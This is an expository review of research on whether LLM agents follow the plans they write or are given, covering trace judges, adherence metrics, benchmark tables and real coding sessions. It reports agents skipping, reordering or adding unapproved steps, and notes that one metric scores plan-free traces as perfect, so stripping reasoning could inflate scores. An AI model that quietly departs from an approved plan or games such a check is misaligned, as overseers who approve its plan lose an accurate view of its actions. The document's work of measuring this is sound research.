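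People can agree about detailed steps when someone has defined the steps carefully. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labeled each step of long computer tasks. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.94 on whether a step completed a subgoal, and 0.85 on whether the subgoal was feasible. But a language model had first split each task into small subgoals, people had corrected the subgoals, and the team had dropped any task with unclear goals. The work took more than 5,000 hours for 305 tasks. Nobody edits an agent's own plan this way before comparing it with the trace.

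### Judging long traces

Most studies of judges on long traces test how well the judges can tell whether a run did what the user wanted, not whether it followed a plan. The two tasks are difficult in similar ways, because in both a judge can miss a small substitution among hundreds of ordinary actions.

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested this with recordings of people using computers, which had a median length of 121 steps. The people carried out pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions within each pair. This produced runs that look competent but don't do what the instruction asks. In one recording of 115 steps, the person draws a logo with a pentagon where the instruction calls for a triangle, but all the later steps, including recolouring and exporting, follow the instruction.

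The harder part of the test consists of runs that three other models often misjudged. The best judge on these runs was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect runs, was 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rejected 90% of the incorrect runs but also 28% of the correct ones. A smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, read each recording in a single pass and erred in the other direction, accepting 94% of the correct runs but also 38% of the incorrect ones. On the remaining runs, several judges scored above 90%.

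Model judges seem to do better with narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three of them with human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The models agreed strongly with people on specific checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions. Judging that requires tracking every action through a long log and working out their combined effect, as does checking whether an agent skipped steps in its plan.

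Length also makes it harder to find where a run went wrong. On the longest quarter of traces in each *AgentProcessBench* (2026) dataset, models lost more accuracy in locating the first error than in grading individual steps. This matters for plans because the first departure may explain all the later ones. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two traces, and accuracy fell sharply on long ones. Two human annotators also agreed less on complex planning (a kappa of 0.71) than on refusals of unsafe requests (0.86).

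The most detailed comparison with people comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-5.6 models label the same steps as their annotators. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. The best model scored 94 on whether a step completed a subgoal, compared with 98 for people, but 62 on whether the subgoal was feasible, compared with 92 for people. It labelled subgoals infeasible in about 5% of cases, compared with 15% for people, and more reasoning lowered its rate further. A judge with this weakness could detect that an agent had skipped a step but would often count this as a failure when the agent could not have done the step.

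### When no plan is visible

Some traces contain no plan to compare with the actions, and tools handle this in incompatible ways. DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* documents a metric that developers can add to their own tests. A language model extracts the plan from the agent's written reasoning and scores the actions against it. If it finds no plan, the run passes with a perfect score of 1. The documentation warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace isn't showing the agent's reasoning, but someone who sees only an average can't tell which runs scored 1 for that reason.

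When a plan is missing, Jia and colleagues' adherence judge must report that and still give a score, but its instructions don't specify which score. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by not using the judge on the coding agent without an explicit plan, or on a commercial data-analysis agent from Snowflake whose planning steps did not appear in its traces. The Snowflake agent may have made plans and ignored them, but its traces would not show this.

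Oota and colleagues' rule-based program leaves out traces without a plan. But they tell their judge to give a 0 when it can't identify any completed plan unit, so these traces would presumably get a 0 from the judge.

How a researcher scores runs with no plan can affect the average more than the agent's behaviour does. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, 40 of them show no plan, and the other 60 have an average adherence of 0.5. The overall average is 0.7 if missing plans score 1, 0.3 if they score 0, and 0.5 if the researcher leaves them out. Leaving them out gives the most sensible figure, provided the researcher also reports that it covers only 60 runs. Under DeepEval's rule, which scores missing plans as 1, a developer could raise the average to 1 by removing the reasoning from every trace.

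## How often agents carry out plans they wrote themselves

The most direct evidence comes from Oota and colleagues' Plan+ReAct setup, in which a model writes a plan and then works in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. The agents carried out every checkable step in the planned order in roughly a third of runs. That rate is low for anyone who approves an agent's work by reading its plan. But the test is strict, and a run that misses one step fails just as a run that ignores the whole plan does.

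Oota and colleagues took their tasks from four standard benchmarks: 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 website tasks from WebArena, and 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They ran everything with three random seeds and allowed 24 actions per task. All three models they tested were mid-sized open models, much weaker than the strongest available in September 2026. The software removed each model's earlier thinking from its context, so an agent could reread its plan but not its reasoning about which step it had reached.

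These are the shares of runs in which the agent kept to its whole plan:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's text doesn't quite match its table. The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which fits every figure except Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the text gives 65.6% to 69.1%, and Oota and colleagues attribute these high rates to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. In the table, WebArena plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps. DeepSeek's and Qwen's WebArena plans were longer than their Mind2Web plans, and Gemma's were about the same length. The text probably describes an earlier set of runs. If the table is right, short plans can't explain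 the higher rates on WebArena. The matching rules might be part of the reason, since Oota and colleagues used different ones for each benchmark.

### What counts as a failure

A run fails the test if the agent skips steps, reorders them, or makes a substitution that the matching program detects. Adding steps doesn't make it fail. We therefore can't tell from the results how often agents improvise, and a run that passes may include actions nobody approved.

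The test also fails some agents that did nothing wrong. An agent that skips a step after explaining why it is no longer needed fails just like one that skips it silently. An agent that runs out of actions halfway through a plan also fails, even if it had followed the plan perfectly until then. Some plans may also have been impossible to complete. Oota and colleagues blocked agents from running tests on the software tasks, yet one of the plans they reproduce calls for running a new test and later the full test suite. That plan came from their hierarchical executor, but an agent in the ordinary loop that wrote a similar plan could not have carried it out. Such plans might account for some of the low rates on SWE-bench.

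On the household tasks, a judging model that saw only the task, the available tools and the plan gave DeepSeek's plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 for quality, and Qwen's 2.76. Poor-looking plans therefore don't seem to be the main problem, at least on these tasks. But a plan that looks sensible can still send the agent to the wrong cupboard, because the agent doesn't know where anything is when it starts, and the judge didn't know either.

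Keeping to the plan and completing the task also came apart, in both directions. DeepSeek completed 48.0% of the household tasks but kept to its plan in only 27.4% of runs, so in about a fifth of runs or more it succeeded without doing what it had planned. On Mind2Web it kept to its plan in 44.6% of runs and completed only 3.8% of tasks. In at least four runs out of ten, then, it did what it had planned and failed anyway. (These are rough bounds, because the plan figures leave out runs with no checkable steps.)

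### Does plan length explain the decline?

Agents were much less likely to complete longer plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 36.7% of its plans with four or five steps, 21.4% of those with six or seven, and none of the few longer ones. But some of this decline would happen even if the agent were equally reliable at every step.

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of how much. Suppose an agent carries out each step with the same probability $p$, independently of the other steps. It then keeps a plan of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. If the plans in the two groups average 4.5 and 6.5 steps, the rate for the shorter plans predicts the rate for the longer ones:

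$$p^{6.5}=\left(p^{4.5}\right)^{6.5/4.5}$$

For DeepSeek on ALFWorld this gives $0.367^{1.44}\approx0.235$, or 23.5%, which is close to the observed 21.4%. The same calculation for every model and benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Model | 4–5 steps, observed | 6–7 steps, predicted | 6–7 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 36.7% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 36.5% | 23.3% | 9.5% |
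| ALFWorld | Gemma | 49.6% | 36.3% | 4.8% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 39.2% | 25.9% | 31.2% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 31.5% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 24.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.6% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 22.3% | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 13.3% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 68.7% | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| WebArena | Qwen | 59.1% | 46.8% | 39.7% |
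| WebArena | Gemma | 65.9% | 54.8% | 53.9% |

Outside ALFWorld, the prediction is within about seven percentage points in all nine cases. So on those benchmarks, plans with six or seven steps seem harder to complete than plans with four or five because they have more steps, and there is little sign that agents handle each step worse.

The implied value of $p$ ranges from 64% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 92% for DeepSeek on WebArena. These values make the agents look better than the share of whole plans completed does, because an agent can carry out most of its steps and still rarely finish a plan. The matching program's mistakes also affect $p$. If the program overlooks one completed step in twenty, $p$ falls by about 5% with no change in what the agent did.

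Qwen and Gemma don't fit the pattern on ALFWorld, where they kept to far fewer of their six- and seven-step plans than the calculation predicts. Some of this is probably noise, because ALFWorld has only 134 tasks, split here by plan length, and Gemma's 4.8% has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. But noise seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between that 4.8% and the predicted 36.3%.

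The assumption that steps are independent is also least plausible on ALFWorld, because an agent that guesses wrong about where a mug is may have to abandon several later steps. Tasks with longer plans are probably also harder. Expert demonstrations average 3.8 steps for examining an object under a lamp and 8.7 for finding two objects and putting both away.

The calculation is less accurate for very short plans. Gemma carried out 70.1% of its Mind2Web plans with fewer than four steps, whereas the calculation, based on its rate for four- and five-step plans, predicts only about half. Short and longer plans must differ in something besides the number of steps, perhaps in how the agent organised them.

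### Differences between planning modes

Before writing a plan, each model chose one of four planning modes: predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search. These correspond to the four executors described earlier, but in this part of the experiment no special executor enforced the choice. A model that said it would split the task into subgoals, for example, still ran in the ordinary loop.

On ALFWorld, the agents followed 30% to 49% of their sequential plans and 1% to 11% of their hierarchical ones. The hierarchical plans were about twice as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of mode from that of length. Mind2Web has enough tasks for a closer look. The table omits the search mode because the models seldom chose it there and its competing alternatives don't form a single ordered plan. The number of plans is the smallest count for any seed.

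| Mind2Web plans | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 56.6% of 808 (average 4.1 steps) | 51.0% of 678 (3.6 steps) | 69.8% of 182 (2.8 steps) |
| Predefined | 29.0% of 363 (4.7 steps) | 25.8% of 64 (4.1 steps) | 15.1% of 8 (4.0 steps) |
| Hierarchical | 14.5% of 104 (9.8 steps) | 17.3% of 481 (6.6 steps) | 22.6% of 1,047 (6.1 steps) |
| All plans | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |

Gemma carried out its plans at the highest rate of the three models in both the sequential and hierarchical modes, but at the lowest rate overall, because it chose the hierarchical mode for most tasks while DeepSeek mostly chose the sequential one. Gemma's lead within each mode doesn't show that it is the most faithful, since its plans were also the shortest in both modes. Among plans of four or five steps, it kept 24.8%, compared with DeepSeek's 39.2%. Gemma does better than DeepSeek when we hold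 the mode constant and worse when we hold the length constant, so I wouldn't rank the models by their overall rates.

Plan length doesn't fully explain the difference. DeepSeek's predefined plans were only slightly longer than its sequential ones, and under the constant-rate assumption it should have kept about 52% of them, but it kept 29%. The order reverses on SWE-bench, where DeepSeek kept 29.6% of its predefined plans and 23.0% of its sequential ones. Because the models chose the mode for each task, these gaps might come from differences between the tasks rather than from how the agent wrote the plan.

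### Plans in real coding sessions

Benchmark runs with mid-sized models may not reliably predict how the commercial agents that developers use will behave. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, 82.9% of them with Claude Code. A language model extracted the planned steps from what the agent wrote, and the researchers added any entries from the agent's task list. They sorted the planned steps and the actions into six broad types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks and sub-agents, and everything else.

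Their measure of divergence is a graded relative of the strict rule. With $L$ of the $K$ planned steps matched in order, as before,

$$\text{divergence}=1-\frac{L}{K}$$

Divergence is 0 for a plan that passes the strict rule and 0.1 when the agent misses one step out of ten, which the strict rule would count as a failure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also counted abandoned steps, planned steps that matched none of the agent's actions, regardless of order. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

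The true figure could be higher or lower. The method sorts actions into only six types, so a plan to run the tests can match any command, and the method misses most substitutions. But when the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, they found 33 that the agent's text did not state as intentions. Some came from an agent's description of a fix. The method may count these steps as abandoned even though the agent never planned them.

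Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that 87% of actions had no counterpart in the plan. They don't interpret this as a great deal of improvisation, and the arithmetic supports them. The median session had six planned steps and 59 actions, so an agent that carried out every step with one action each would still have 53 unmatched actions.

A more awkward problem is deciding which text is the plan. In 535 sessions the agent wrote both a task list and a prose plan, and the two overlapped little, with an average F1 of 0.275. Agents tend to write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two, so their figure doesn't measure how much of the early list the agent carried out, which is what someone who approved only that list would want to know.

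Greater divergence from the plan did not predict that a person would later correct the agent's work. Perhaps most departures were harmless, or developers didn't notice the harmful ones. The analysis covers only the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log of actions, so it provides no evidence about agents that did not state their plans.

### Departures among recorded failures

Another kind of evidence comes from counting departures from the plan in runs that went wrong. The web-research traces that Jia and colleagues used to test their judges come from the TRAIL/GAIA dataset. Of the 281 errors in those traces, 65 (23%) were adherence errors. Annotators rated 52 of these 65 as high-impact, and those 52 made up 40% of all high-impact errors.

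The other half of the dataset, which Jia and colleagues used for development, shows the same tendency less strongly. Of its 289 errors, 61 concerned adherence, and 41 of those were high-impact. Across both halves, this agent, at least, made more errors in carrying out the plan (126) than in writing it (31).

The annotators gave each test error about two categories on average, so an adherence error may also be a poor choice of tool. The counts cover only departures that an annotator considered a mistake and leave out harmless ones, such as a harmless change of order. This may be one reason the recorded departures look so serious. Nobody counted the planned steps that went well, so we can't turn the 65 errors into a failure rate per step or per plan.

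*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from systems of several cooperating agents into 14 types. One type, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, makes up 13.2% of the failures. The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so this is a share of the failure labels, not of the runs.

The mismatch label also compares an action with the reasoning behind it, not with an overall plan. An agent that forgot the third step of its five-step plan would get the label only if its reasoning at some point contradicted what it did. A language model assigned most of the labels, with a kappa of 0.77 against human annotators. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same 13.2% rate for its own traces, but its other percentages also match those of Cemri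 and colleagues, so it probably repeats their results and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

Users complain about departures from plans too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work. Of the 6,623 instances they found, 763 (11.5%) were what they call execution deviation, such as departing from a plan the agent had agreed with the user. They warn that such counts don't show how common a failure is, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. Users also have to notice a departure before they can complain about it. In a survey of 73 experienced users for the same paper, the failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

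## What agents do with a plan they are given

Agents also depart from plans they are given. Liu and colleagues altered SWE-agent's four-phase plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) and found that each model has its own way of working, learned in training. Giving the model a plan changes how it works, sometimes a lot, but seldom replaces what it learned.

They tested four models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified: GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI; Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral; and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. Each model worked under eight settings:

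- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with runs of the repository's existing tests at the start and end
- the standard plan with a closing summary of the changes
- a reordered plan, with reproduction after the patch
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

### Under the standard plan

Each cell in this table shows compliance first for runs that fixed the bug, then for runs that did not.

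| Model | Bugs fixed | Phases carried out | Phases in order | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

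Devstral-small did nearly everything in the plan and also ran the repository's existing tests, which the plan does not mention. Its phase fidelity of 0.80 implies that it did so in almost every run.

GPT-5 mini carried out about three of the four phases on average, often going straight from navigation to patching without reproducing the bug. It also ran existing tests in most runs. Its phase and order scores are identical, so the phases it carried out came in the planned order.

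The DeepSeek models also skipped reproducing the bug in many runs. When they did reproduce it, they often did so before looking at the code, which lowered their order scores. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan.

According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini follows the plan more closely on harder problems and skips reproduction on easier ones, where the bug report often reveals the location of the fault. The scores only partly support this. Among the bugs it fixed, phase compliance was 0.72 for easy problems and 0.85 for hard ones, but among those it failed to fix, compliance was 0.82 for easy problems and 0.62 for hard ones. Its average on easy problems was therefore at least 0.72, and it would have had to fix more than 43% of the hard problems for its average on them to reach that. It may follow the plan more closely on the hard problems it can handle and less closely on the rest.

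### With no plan

When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan and left only a general request to fix the issue, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, with some other actions in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of this sequence, often skipping reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

With the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for phase compliance. An agent that only navigates and patches would score 0.5, so the plan seems to have added about one phase to a typical run. Devstral-small's high compliance with the standard plan is little evidence that it follows instructions, because it does roughly the same things without being asked.

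All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan less closely than most, so a model can apparently benefit from a plan that it doesn't follow very well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan keeps the model's reasoning focused on the goal. They note that the DeepSeek models' runs became shorter and less complex without it, as if the models had settled on an answer too early.

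Without the plan, each model also fixed some bugs that it had failed to fix with it: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Many of these gains were probably luck. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then repeatedly patched the code and failed its own test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They find this alarming as well as interesting, because if a model fixes a bug without reproducing it, the answer may have been in its training data.

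### Plans with a phase missing

Removing one phase from the plan shows whether the agent will skip it. In the table below, the first figure is again for runs that fixed the bug. Phase compliance now covers only the three phases left in the plan, and fidelity falls if the agent carries out the removed phase.

| Model | No reproduction: phases | No reproduction: fidelity | No validation: phases | No validation: fidelity |
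|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Devstral-small did not follow the hint. A fidelity of 0.53 for a three-phase plan means that a typical run contained between two and three kinds of phase that were not in the plan. Running existing tests can hardly account for all of them, so the model evidently went on reproducing bugs.

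The cause of GPT-5 mini's lower fidelity is less clear. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the model's tendency to reproduce bugs, but running existing tests would produce nearly the same score by itself. Adding one extra kind of phase to every run gives a fidelity of 0.75, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.75 to 0.76, so it probably left out reproduction in most runs, as the plan implied.

DeepSeek-V3 appears to have validated its patches more often when the plan omitted validation than when the plan asked for validation but omitted reproduction. When only reproduction was omitted, it scored about 0.67 for phases, which is what an agent gets for navigating and patching but never validating. When only validation was omitted, its fidelity of 0.84 to 0.87 implies that it carried out an extra phase, almost certainly validation, in at least half of its runs. This is probably because a model that has written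 a test to reproduce a bug tends to run it again after the patch, which counts as validation, while a model that skipped reproduction has no such test to run. If so, whether DeepSeek-V3 validated its patch depended more on whether it had already written a test than on whether the plan asked for validation.

DeepSeek-R1's scores in these settings are weak evidence of whether it follows plans. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format, so the commands failed repeatedly and SWE-agent eventually ended the run. The same thing happened in most of its runs without validation. A phase score of 0.20 there reflects runs that ended before the model had done much, so it doesn't show that the model chose to ignore the plan.

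The incomplete plans lowered success rates more than having no plan did, according to Liu and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1's broken runs contribute to that conclusion, but other models show the effect too. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell only a little when the whole plan was removed, but a great deal when only validation was. Devstral-small's also fell noticeably when the plan omitted reproduction. Both models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out reproduction, perhaps partly because they treat an omission as an instruction to skip that step. An incomplete plan may therefore suppress useful steps that the model would otherwise have taken.

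### Extra, moved and repeated phases

One plan told agents to run existing tests before navigation and again after validation. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests, and their success rates fell only slightly under the plan, probably by chance. GPT-5 mini moved its first test run to the start, as instructed, but Devstral-small still navigated first. DeepSeek-V3, which hardly ever ran existing tests by choice, skipped more of the plan and fixed fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues think the long output from the early tests led it to repair the test environment instead of finding the bug.

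Adding a sentence about a closing summary made little difference to three of the models, presumably because the summary comes after the main work. DeepSeek-R1 again failed to format its tool calls, this time in 413 runs. The meaning of one harmless sentence is unlikely to have caused this, which suggests that the model was brittle in this software.

Moving reproduction to after the patch conflicts directly with Devstral-small's usual order, which it mostly kept. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan required, but it tends to do that anyway. It fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, a difference that could be due to chance. The order scores in this setting are also harder to interpret, because a test the agent writes after the patch could count as either reproduction or validation.

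In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether a plan loses influence as the context fills up. They put the standard plan back into the context every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, but the other three models' compliance stayed about the same, so the reminders must have helped them in some way that the phase scores don't measure. Liu and colleagues say the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. Such exploration still counts as navigation, so even twenty steps of it would not lower an agent's compliance score.

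### Habits from training

Liu and colleagues conclude that models learn a workflow in training and fall back on it when they have no plan or one that conflicts with it. The best evidence is Devstral-small, which goes through much the same phases in much the same order whether it gets the standard plan, no plan, or a plan with a phase deleted or moved. The models also behave differently from one another when given the same software and instructions, so those differences must come from the models.

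The conclusion fits the other models less well. GPT-5 mini ran the existing tests first when told to, and DeepSeek-V3, when given the standard plan, did work it would otherwise have skipped. Both habit and instruction affect what an agent does, and their relative influence varies by model.

The models plausibly learned in training what they do without a plan, but the evidence for this is indirect, since the study did not examine what any of them had learned from. Liu and colleagues say they are speculating about causes. Besides the way developers fine-tune models, the possible causes they suggest are the growing context, benchmark solutions that leaked into the training data, and training that favours short-term rewards, which they offer as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls. The reminder experiment bears on the growing context, and the harder benchmark described below bears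 on leaked solutions. Nothing in the study isolates the effect of rewards.

A developer can still use the result without knowing its cause. Before relying on an instructed plan, the developer can run the agent without one and see what it does. The agent will probably carry out any planned steps that it also takes in that run, so it makes sense to check the others.

### Does following the plan go with success?

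The relationship between following the plan and fixing the bug varied by model. Runs that fixed the bug followed the plan more closely than failed runs for Devstral-small ($p = 0.00001$) and DeepSeek-R1 ($p = 0.032$), where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if following the plan and fixing the bug were unrelated. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same tendency, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.60$). GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely in failed runs, but this could also be chance ($p = 0.285$).

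Even the clear differences are small. Devstral-small's compliance score averaged 0.92 in successful runs and 0.90 in failed ones, so it would be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular patch works. The difference is highly statistically significant mainly because the model's scores vary little and there are hundreds of runs.

GPT-5 mini's negative result reversed on hard problems, where successful runs averaged 0.83 for overall compliance and failed runs 0.68. On easy and medium problems, its failed runs complied more. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar gap on hard problems, 0.88 against 0.64. These figures are shaky because the benchmark has only a few dozen hard problems, but they would make sense if skipping steps does more harm when the fix is not obvious.

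None of this shows that compliance causes success, because an agent that gets confused may both abandon the plan and fail to fix the bug. The experiments with altered plans are better evidence about causes. They show that the plan's text affects success, but not that it does so by getting the agent to complete the phases. DeepSeek-R1's success fell the most when the plan was removed, even though it had followed the plan loosely, and reminders helped three models whose compliance didn't change.

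### Luck and harder bugs

An agent given the same bug and the same plan twice may fix the bug once and fail once. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept only the bugs on which a model got the same result each time. That left 401 bugs for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. The share of bugs on which the result changed ranged from 20% for GPT-5 mini to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A difference of a few bugs between two plans is therefore very little evidence that one plan is better.

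Average compliance was almost the same on the stable bugs as on the full set, so the compliance scores are more reliable than the success rates. Restricting the comparison to stable bugs also cut the number of bugs that models fixed only without a plan, from 34 to 4 for GPT-5 mini and from 28 to 16 for Devstral-small. Some of the remaining cases may still be due to luck. A model with a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt will fail three times in a row about half the time, and will still have a 20% chance of fixing it on the next attempt, regardless of the plan.

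Liu and colleagues also tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose creators chose code that is less likely to be in training data. Compliance fell by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models mostly alternated between navigation and patching and often never reached validation. The drop is consistent with the idea that familiarity with the older benchmark had inflated compliance, but harder bugs alone could also explain it.

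The comparison rests on a small sample. The models could solve so few of the 266 Python problems in SWE-bench Pro that Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan. This selection also favours the standard plan, because some of those fixes were due to luck that would not carry over to runs with other plans.

### Procedures outside software repair

An agent repairing software repeatedly runs into surprises, and some of its departures from the plan are reactions to them. A scripted interview removes almost all such surprises. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) gave a model playing a support agent a list of 10 to 15 pieces of information to collect from a customer, in a fixed order and with one question per turn. The same model, in a separate context, played the customer and gave only the correct answer each time.

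Across 11 models, the share of interviews without an error ranged from 47.8% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.3% for GPT-4.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 59.5%. These are 2025 models, but the task is about as simple as an ordered procedure can be. Extra reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.1 scored 53.5% with it and 52.5% without, and one version of Kimi K2 did slightly worse with it.

The totals are again low largely because there are many steps. With an average of 12.5 questions, and assuming an equal chance of error on each, these rates correspond to getting between 94% and 98% of the questions right. The agents may have kept to the order more often than this, because the test also fails an agent that alters an answer, and the model playing the customer can make mistakes.

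Wrong order seems to be a smaller problem than missing steps. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into checks that a program can run on a trace. One task concerns an airline passenger who is shouting and refuses to stow a bag. The checks require the agent to notify the pilot, try to calm the passenger and arrange a report, and the notification must come first. Six models attempted 285 tasks from six domains, five times each, and failed 10,895 checks. In 76% of those failures, an action was missing, either one that was required in itself or one that had to come before or after another. Wrong order can account for at most part of the remaining 24%.

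But that 76% overstates the number of separate omissions. For example, an agent that never notifies the pilot fails three checks, one for the missing notification and two for the order. An action with the wrong details also counts as missing. Still, the result agrees with the SWE-agent runs, where the models lost more of their order score by leaving phases out than by moving them. Anand and colleagues also found that weaker models often changed a record before looking anything up, an ordering mistake caused by skipping the lookup.

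Agents can reach the right answer while skipping nearly the whole procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) put business procedures into the prompts of four models. In a procedure for checking a business customer's identity, the agents reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the model, without using any of the prescribed verification tools. That procedure was an extreme case. Across 12 procedures, the models used at least half of the expected tools in 76% to 95% of runs.

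This adherence score ignores order, but Schabert and Peters also measured how often each model used its most common sequence of tools, among the runs that passed the half-the-tools test. The average was 53% for the smallest model and 74% for the best. Some of the variation is legitimate because some procedures branch. The procedure for classifying dangerous goods does not branch, but GLM 5, one of the larger models, used six different sequences for it. When the software released the procedure one step at a time, GLM 5 used only one sequence.

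In regulated work, a step taken out of order can matter even if the result is right. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks with rules drawn from regulations. In one banking task, the agent must first tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation, and then ask them to approve the draft of a dispute. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but only 13.8% also passed every check on the process.

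Most of that gap is unrelated to the order of steps. Of the 466 runs with the right outcome and a faulty process, 329 failed only a judging model's review, mainly because of what the agent told or failed to tell the customer. The other 137 broke fixed rules, which cover order, permissions and whether the submitted form matches the one the customer approved. The software submitted a form only after the customer had confirmed it, so agents could not get that sequence wrong. They were free to choose the order of other steps, and in 47 of the 140 insurance runs the agent reached the right outcome but broke the same ordering rule.

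## When departing from a plan is justified

Most measures of plan fidelity lower an agent's score when it leaves its plan, even if it has learned that the plan is wrong. Jia and colleagues tell their adherence judge to give a high score to an agent that follows a flawed plan perfectly, and a low score to one that gets correct results by ignoring its plan. This is a sensible way to measure fidelity but would be a bad way to choose between agents.

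### Plans as resources

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes the classic argument that plans don't govern action. She begins with two kinds of navigator. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, and if something unexpected happens, changes the plan before responding. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, waves, current and stars. This navigator can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course.

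Suchman argues that all action, however carefully planned, is basically like that of the Trukese navigator, who starts with a goal and responds to conditions as they arise. People often find out what is possible, or even what they want, only after they have started. A plan is one of the resources they use along the way, and its vagueness is not a fault, because nobody can foresee the circumstances. People can also nearly always describe what they did as carrying out some plan, so such descriptions are weak evidence that a plan produced the action.

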